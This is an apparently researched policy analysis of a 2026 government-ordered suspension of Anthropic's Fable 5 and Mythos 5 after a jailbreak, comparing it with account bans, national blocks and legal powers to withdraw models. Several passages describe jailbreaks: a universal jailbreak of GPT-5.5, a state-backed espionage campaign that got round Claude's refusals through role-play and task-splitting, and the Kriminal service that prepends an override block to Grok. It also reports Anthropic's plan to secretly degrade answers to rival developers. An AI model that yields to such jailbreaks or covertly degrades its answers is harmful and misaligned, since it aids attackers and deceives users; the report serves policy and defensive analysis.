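Anthropic probably didn't need to take Fable 5 offline to train a classifier, because it had already changed the model's restrictions while people were using it. The protein question was getting a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article that week. Anthropic had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be building rival models. After a public outcry, it switched within about a day to openly moving those users to Opus 4.8.

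Anthropic could have used the same mechanism as a stopgap, sending every request to review or repair code to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have lost Fable 5's help for about two weeks, but everyone else could have kept using it. This function removal would have closed the route that Amazon's researchers had found. It would not have protected against an unknown jailbreak in some other kind of request, so officials who feared one might not have accepted it.

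Anthropic's leaders believed that the bypass was harmless and might well have left it alone without pressure from officials. But the officials allowed only 90 minutes, which was too short for a repair. A two-week deadline, backed by the threat of the export order, might have produced the same repair with far less disruption. That is a guess, since Anthropic might have spent the two weeks arguing.

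During the dispute, Anthropic also made two changes that did not require the model to be offline. It began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, for people who find ways to get hacking help from Fable 5. These changes may well prove more useful than the classifier, because they make Anthropic more likely to hear of a serious jailbreak early.

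### Who paid for the 19 days

Anthropic apologised to its customers but gave no figure for their losses. Most probably lost little. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies can have built anything that depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting every minute that Friday evening, and at 9:59 p.m. Washington time it received an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead. A developer could switch by changing one name in a program, though the program might then work less well.

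Some customers waited more than 19 days to regain access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, but promised only that access would return "as quickly as possible" for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Security teams had more to lose. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that preceded Mythos 5. Defenders could fix these vulnerabilities before attackers found them. If a team finds a flaw two weeks late, it stays open for two more weeks. But the order didn't cover Mythos Preview, so partners who already had it could presumably go back to it, losing only the improvements in Mythos 5.

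Some organisations also lost access for longer than others. Approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, after 14 days without it. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including all the foreign ones. Much of the software these organisations protect is used both in the US and abroad, so a flaw that a foreign partner finds late can hurt Americans too.

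Small organisations never had Mythos 5 and are unlikely to qualify for it. Moussouris points out that they often need the most help. Fable 5 was the best model available to them, and the stricter classifier now sends some of their security work to Opus 4.8.

The order also created legal work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of people who use their AI tools. Companies that build these controls pay for them even if there is never another order.

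Moussouris had dealt with overbroad export rules before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on the export of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The original wording was so broad that people who report flaws or help the victims of an attack would have needed licences before sharing urgent information. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. Her experience makes her well placed to explain how such rules go wrong, but it also means she had a firm view of export controls before the Fable 5 order.

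### GPT-5.5 stayed online

Two months earlier, UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to OpenAI, it drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request that the company had supplied for the test, including in long agent tasks. That jailbreak was broader than the one from Amazon's researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do one kind of borderline task.

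OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. UK AISI, which had built the universal jailbreak, tried to check the result but couldn't because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured version. OpenAI says its final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that other outside testers had found and confirmed, which is some evidence that the repairs worked.

GPT-5.5 stayed available. In June, Anthropic was still citing it as a public model that could find the flaws in Amazon's report. In August, OpenAI announced that newer models would replace one version, GPT-5.5 Instant, in what looks like an ordinary upgrade.

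The same pattern recurred with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 came back. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, such as the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and a live view of what the classifiers flagged. An outsider would need longer, but perhaps not long enough to make an attack impractical.

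If the breadth of a jailbreak had decided the matter, GPT-5.5 would have been a better candidate for suspension than Fable 5, though there may have been other reasons to treat them differently. An official said in June that other models had not reached Mythos's level. GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists it with Mythos Preview as one of two models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 give the official's explanation some support, since the model could discover flaws and write pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

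OpenAI also started repairing its safeguards at once, whereas Anthropic disputed that it had a problem. Officials might reasonably trust a company more for responding as OpenAI did. Still, the two GPT cases show that a provider can deal with a universal jailbreak by repeatedly patching and testing, without withdrawing the model. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether this is safe, because they can't see what attackers did with GPT-5.5 during the repairs.

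Moussouris expected the shutdown to make other American companies overcautious, for fear that the government would single them out next. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and admits that they can also get in the way of harmless users. The shutdown may have had little to do with this strictness, although the timing fits her prediction. Outside testing of GPT-5.6 began on 3 June, before the order, and OpenAI describes the strictness as its usual practice of starting conservatively.

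### How long a withdrawal can keep an ability scarce

Even a permanent withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have kept their abilities from attackers only until somebody released an equally capable model without effective safeguards. That model would most likely be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months. UK AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI compared one of the same models with a closed model released four months before it.

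| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

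These figures also matter for Amazon's technique, because GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, one of the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration for Anthropic. So by the month of the shutdown, GLM-5.2 could probably reproduce the demonstration too, and nobody could withdraw that model. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

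A withdrawal could have done more to limit access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. If open-weight models trail Mythos 5, released on 9 June, by the lag Epoch AI reports, one would match it in December 2026 or January 2027. In that case, a permanent withdrawal would have delayed access to those abilities by about half a year, and the actual withdrawal lasted roughly a tenth of that time.

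The estimate is rough. UK AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. A long withdrawal might also have lengthened the lag, because some Chinese developers train their models partly on American models' answers. Moussouris, who makes this point, thinks losing Fable 5 for 19 days inconvenienced those developers but did not slow them down.

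Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded during the shutdown that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. This seems a little too strong. UK AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders, and half a year is long enough to find and fix many flaws. But defenders can use that time only if they have the better model. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners gave them a head start, and suspending it for everyone wasted part of it.

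By the autumn, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous in practice.

Firefox developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out the flaw from the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. No provider or government can suspend a model that people have already downloaded, so the useful response here is to get the update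 to users faster.

### Did attacks fall?

Neither Anthropic's account of the episode nor Moussouris's articles give a count of AI-assisted attacks before, during and after the shutdown, which would be the most direct test of its effect. Moussouris writes that adversaries "kept right at it with GPT-5.5 and other highly capable models". This is believable given how easily they could switch, but she offers no numbers.

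A count of attacks would be hard to interpret. Fable 5 was public for only three days before the order, which is too short to establish a normal level of misuse. Victims often discover a break-in weeks later, and they may never learn which model the attacker used. Attacks made with Fable 5 would certainly fall after the shutdown, but this would not show that it prevented any attacks, since the same people could have switched to another model.

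Anthropic is better placed than anyone to find out whether other people used Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and what they did with the answers. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. When the order arrived, three days after the model's launch, the company should have had a record of nearly everything people had asked it. Anthropic could have searched that record, but it didn't say in its 30 June announcement whether it had. If the search had found dozens of people probing hospital software, the government's case would look much stronger. Moussouris's case would look much stronger if the search had found only programmers fixing their own code.

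## Account bans and national blocks: where users go when access is cut

When a provider bans an attacker or a government blocks a chatbot, some of the people affected regain access. AI companies have described banned users who came back with new or stolen accounts, but they haven't published how often this happens. Researchers have better data on national blocks, but it is mostly about programmers in Italy, who had much weaker reasons to evade a block than a spy or an extortionist has.

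### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

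Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators used a role-play jailbreak. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

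The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so it's impossible to work out how long it ran undetected. Over the ten days after the discovery, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned organisations attacked by the group. It also improved its classifiers for hacking requests.

The bans stopped those accounts from attacking anyone else, but they couldn't undo the earlier break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams lasting access to victims' networks, so those teams could keep spying without Claude. Only the victims could shut them out, so warning the victims may have done more good than banning the accounts.

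Anthropic didn't report where the operators went next. They still had their own software, which connected Claude to hacking tools that anyone can download, and they could probably have adapted it to another capable model. The method remained in use after the bans. About a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now worked in much the same way. Free software now provides much of what the 2025 group had to build.

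Taking Claude offline for those ten days would have cut off the group's remaining accounts immediately, instead of one by one. But it would have cut off every other Claude user too, and the group could have used the time to move to another model. Banning the accounts seems the better choice, unless the group was doing a lot of damage through accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet found.

### New accounts, stolen accounts and local models

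Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). That figure counts accounts rather than people, and one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic banned those accounts but expects whoever was behind them to open more, so it has built tools to recognise the same behaviour.

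Even if a banned attacker always comes back, they lose some time to the ban. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker works for 10 days before the provider notices and then needs 2 days to get a new account. If this keeps happening, the attacker is locked out for 2 days in every 12, or about 17% of the time. That share rises to about 29% if the provider detects the attacker after 5 days instead of 10, or if getting a new account takes 4 days instead of 2. Slow detection and easy sign-up therefore both weaken a ban.

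Sign-up seems to be fairly easy for people willing to pay. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that open accounts in bulk, supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks or create false identities. Other attackers steal legitimate customers' API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Anthropic reports that a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

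Stolen access is also plentiful. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and released on Telegram in August 2026. Okta, which sells login security, found thousands of still-valid login tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of API keys.

A stolen key poses the same problem for a provider as an indirect prompt injection, because the account in the logs belongs to a victim. The hacktivist's software switched between stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but the owner's product may then stop working until someone replaces the key.

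Some attackers don't need to regain access after a ban because the tools they built work without it. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on models installed on the agency's own computers, so Anthropic's ban ended the design work but did not stop the surveillance. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

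Anthropic caught some operations early. In June 2026, for example, it banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no sign that the operators had got beyond a pilot. A ban at that stage can prevent more harm than one after the software is finished, although the operators might still finish it with another company's model.

One case suggests that banned users return and spread their work across providers. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic used the tip to find a Claude account that was producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. It isn't clear whether the operator moved to Claude because of OpenAI's bans or had been using both all along.

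Nobody can calculate a return rate from cases like these. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so it can't distinguish an attacker who gives up after a ban from one who moves to a rival. The cases are also the most notable ones the company found, which may make attackers look more persistent than they usually are. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many of their owners came back.

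### Kriminal, a jailbreak sold by subscription

A banned user can also pay somebody else for access. The operators of Kriminal, a chatbot, openly advertise it to criminals as an AI with no guardrails. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (19 August 2026) covered research into it. Subscriptions cost $12.99 to $99 a month, payable in cryptocurrency.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code Kriminal's website sends to visitors' browsers lists xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats and agent tasks. The operators had claimed that Kriminal was not a jailbreak of somebody else's model. The service adds the same block of text to every request to get the model to ignore its safeguards. It also offers models from Mistral and Meta, as well as Claude, though the code doesn't show how the operators get access to Claude.

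Kriminal makes substitution easier because its customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. They also don't need an xAI account, so xAI can't ban them individually. Grok's terms forbid jailbreaking and reselling, but SiliconANGLE found no public statement on whether xAI had closed the accounts behind the service.

ThreatDown argues that no single company can shut Kriminal down, because the operators rent each part from a different supplier. Removing it would take about a dozen separate complaints. This is probably right about removing it completely, but xAI alone could disrupt much of the service. Closing the operators' account would cut every customer off from the main model at once. xAI could also search incoming requests for the fixed block of text. The operators could then open another account, reword the text or rely on the Mistral and Meta models they already offer. Their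 customers would probably notice a drop in quality, at least for a while.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier tool, advertised on a criminal forum in February 2025, that also worked by placing instructions on top of Grok. Kriminal's operators could still use Grok this way a year and a half later.

Fewer criminals may rely on these services than the advertised numbers suggest. Kriminal's website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are roughly right, users have sent only about eight messages each on average, and the operators have reason to exaggerate. Rapid7, another security company, considers the demand for criminal AI real but finds that many of the services are short-lived or deceptive. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly gave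 its customers a different model and stole their login details. An attacker who loses a normal account can therefore find a replacement, but it may be worse than the original or a scam.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over concerns about how OpenAI collected and used personal data. Access returned in late April after OpenAI responded. The order was unrelated to jailbreaks, but because it was sudden and covered one country, researchers could compare Italians with their neighbours.

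The researchers used data from GitHub, which records the time of every public contribution. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Italy. For example, if activity falls by 5% in Italy and by 2% in France over the same days, they attribute the remaining 3 percentage points to the ban. This works only if activity in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

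Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published the first results while the ban was still in force. They compared about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France and found that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days, then recovered. This narrow measure of output counted only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only about 2.4% of the users published one on a given day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

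Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a study of more than 36,000 users that measured output differently, and the earlier result did not hold. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant effect on Italian output overall, although programmers resolved fewer reported bugs and tasks. Less experienced users became more active for a couple of days. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in ways that beginners struggled to spot, so losing it may have saved them time.

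Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found that productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the country's ChatGPT ban. It fell most among the newest users.

| Study | Countries compared with Italy | Time covered after the ban began | Effect on output | Effect on less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | About a week | Releases down about 50% for two working days, in one group | No clear pattern |
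| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | No significant overall change | About 10% more likely to be active for two days |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks, including four after the ban | Down 6.4% during the ban | Down 15.2% among the newest quarter |

The longer study is the better guide to a suspension's effects, because the shorter one covers only four working days just before Easter, too few to judge a month-long ban. But the two teams also defined inexperience and output differently, and they disagree on whether beginners gained or lost. Both studies cover only public projects, and neither team could identify which programmers had been using ChatGPT before the ban.

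### How Italians got round the ban

Both versions of Kreitmeir and Raschky's work contain the same evidence on circumvention. On the first working day of the ban, Italian Google searches about VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's index. The index measures interest in a topic relative to that topic's peak, so the 52 points are not a share of all searches. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed.

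The researchers couldn't get daily figures on VPN use, and people who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, so they also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians who connected through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by just under 10% that week, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

These figures show that some people tried to get round the ban and some probably succeeded, but not what share of ChatGPT's Italian users did so. A fall in productivity over the whole month would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had quickly regained access. Bonabi and colleagues also found no steady recovery as people had more time to set up a VPN. Output was about 8% down in the first week, close to normal in the third and about 7% down in the fourth, though the last estimate is uncertain. Many employers forbid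 VPNs on work computers, which may have kept some programmers out.

The two teams disagree about whether Italians could use another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Their account is more convincing, but it leaves out Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was already in preview. They also checked whether programmers had moved to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If many had, output should have held up better in the programming languages Copilot supported, but it fell by a similar amount in supported and unsupported languages.

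Users who lose one model today have far more alternatives than an Italian programmer had in April 2023, so ordinary users would probably replace it more easily, as Fable 5's users could by switching to Opus 4.8. But people now rely on AI for much more of their work, so if every good model became unavailable at once, the loss would probably exceed 6.4%.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported on 9 January that xAI had restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Researchers had earlier found Grok producing thousands of such images an hour. Critics called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective", since anyone willing to pay could still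 make the images.

Indonesia imposed its block the next day and Malaysia the day after, so neither block can have caused the subscription rule. xAI announced further limits on editing pictures of real people later that month, and both countries had restored access by early February. The blocks may have hastened those limits, but their effect is hard to separate from the pressure other governments were putting on the company at the same time.

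No published study appears to have measured how many Indonesians or Malaysians got round the blocks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky tried to do for Italy. Even a block that nobody got round would have protected people only partly, because users in other countries could still have made images of someone in Jakarta. Removing the image function everywhere would have protected victims from those users too, and Grok's other features could have stayed available.

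The images could also come from another company's product. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July, researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Grok to produce graphic sexual and violent images with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT. This is direct evidence that one product can substitute for another for that kind of image, but the article doesn't describe the images as showing real people, so it isn't evidence that the January problem had returned.

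### What carries over to determined attackers

The Italian evidence probably understates how easily serious attackers can get round a national block, because many of them routinely hide their location. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, for example, but it found that people working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies had used Claude with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Russian developers of software for attack drones got in through rented servers abroad. A national block is better at keeping out people who are mildly curious or whose employers forbid VPNs, few of whom are dangerous.

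Whether users get around a ban depends as much on motive as on skill. An Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT could still write code, only a little more slowly. A Russian-speaking extortionist in Anthropic's report hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one victim's data, so it could be worth spending a good deal of time or money to regain access. A single account ban usually only delays such people, and estimates of U, the share of harm that cannot move to a substitute, should be low when another model can do the same job.

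The same extortionist later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, all of which failed. Given that much effort, the extortionist presumably thought the available models weren't good enough. Withholding the most capable model can therefore deny attackers something they want, at least until open-weight models catch up some months later.

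Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models among the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used older and smaller Claude models, and did serious damage with them. Anthropic credits the newer models' safeguards. That is plausible, but Fable 5 was available for only part of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

The behaviour of less skilled attackers is harder to predict. Someone who has copied a jailbreak from a forum may not know how to buy a stolen account, and may give up after a ban. Others will pay for a service like Kriminal. Providers could learn more about how many people do each by sharing details of those they ban, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, and counting how many appear on another company's platform within a month.

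## What powers governments have to suspend an AI model

Italy used data-protection law to block ChatGPT, and the US government used export law against Fable 5, neither of which was written for AI models. The European Union has had a specific power to suspend AI models since August 2026. Congress is still debating one, so a US official who wants a model offline quickly has to use a law written for something else.

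### Export controls by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates what US companies may send abroad. Most of its controls are published rules and lists, but it can also inform a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The company must then stop that export until it gets a licence, and BIS doesn't have to hold a hearing or publish evidence before sending the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the Fable order to Anthropic as one of these "is informed" letters. According to Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

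Commerce cited two provisions. The first covers exports that could serve military intelligence in a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order badly, because the order covered Canadians as well as Russians, and the letter did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, fits such a broad order better because it allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

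The order also covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported them to China. The rule applies to people on student or work visas but not to citizens or permanent residents.

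The rule could apply broadly if it covers hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. Greenberg Traurig warns companies about software that sends requests to a model automatically. If a hospital in Ohio had a record-keeping program that used Fable 5 in the background, a nurse on a work visa could trigger a deemed export by asking for a summary of a patient's notes, without knowing that Fable 5 was involved.

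### Whether answering a prompt is an export

All this assumes that a provider "releases" a model when it answers a user's prompt. The law doesn't establish that, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable 5 is in much the same position as a cloud customer. They send text and get text back, but never see the code or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

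Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. But ordinary software raises a similar problem. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version that a computer runs, though this is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule still doesn't cover the finished version, so it is hard to argue that the possibility of distillation makes every chat a release.

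The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer. If an answer contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, the provider has clearly released that information to the user. This theory seems more promising for a future order aimed at particular kinds of answer than for Lutnick's letter, which restricted the two models as a whole and did not specify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

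There is also an exception for software already in wide public circulation, which creates a problem for the government over Fable 5. If access counts as release, the exception might apply, because Anthropic had arguably released the model to the general public before the order arrived. If it doesn't, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States. The exception would help Anthropic less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

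The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights themselves. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology, and copying them to a server abroad looks much more like an ordinary export.

Other laws don't clearly fill the gap. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. A separate order on foreign threats to communications technology concerns imports. The Commerce Department might once have put the models on its published control list, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

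### How a company can challenge the letter

A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence, which BIS may refuse. It can also appeal, normally within 45 days, to the under secretary who runs BIS. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to pause it.

Companies have less recourse in court against export-control orders than against most agency decisions. They usually challenge arbitrary decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of that statute. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, and perhaps that it plainly exceeds what Congress authorised.

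Legion Legaltech sued the government over the Fable order on 23 June. It disputed that using a hosted model amounts to a release, and argued that the models are informational materials. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide either point. A provider that is losing customers every day can't easily wait for a ruling, so it will usually negotiate, as Anthropic did. This gives officials a lot of leverage even when their legal position is weak.

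### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It arranges for the government to test models early but gives nobody the power to block a release.

DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) describes a new benchmarking process under the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments, through bodies that include the NSA. Agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Participating developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days (Akin, *Trump Administration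 and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*).

CAISI already had agreements with major developers to test unreleased models for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new process to build on that work.

The order also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises companies to consider what they might reveal about their intellectual property, and to whom, before joining the clearinghouse or the testing scheme. Other parts of the order could reduce the harm from a jailbreak without changing the model or suspending access to it. State and local authorities get more access to AI tools for defending their systems, and the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

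Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. This limit applies only to actions taken under the order, and Commerce kept its export powers. Lutnick could therefore demand a licence for Fable 5 soon after the president had ruled out licensing under the order.

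The scheme may since have become less voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. After what happened in June, companies may find it hard to refuse a government request, whatever the order says about licensing.

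### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also ask for a milder measure, such as a fix that reduces a particular risk.

The Act's panel of independent scientists could start a case by alerting the Commission to a model they suspect of posing a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the provider. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, and the provider must give it access, possibly including the source code. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests measures. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to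 reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

Article 93 sets a looser test for withdrawing or recalling a model than for requiring measures to reduce a risk. The Commission can require those measures only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from a very capable model. Withdrawal or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires the Commission's actions to be proportionate, so it would struggle to defend recalling a model over a minor jailbreak that a patch could fix.

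The procedure gives the provider more protection. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A very rich company could in theory pay the fine and still not comply, at least for a while.

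Providers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them apply only from 2 August 2026. The Commission therefore couldn't have used Article 93 against Fable 5 in June. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal didn't change Article 93 or its starting date.

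### Incident reports under California's SB 53

A government must know about a problem before it can judge whether to suspend a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Laws like these are part of what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus on frontier AI, centred on getting developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

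California's SB 53 doesn't let the state suspend a model after an incident is reported, and many jailbreaks would never lead to a report. The incidents the law covers include theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would almost certainly not have counted as a covered incident.

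### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

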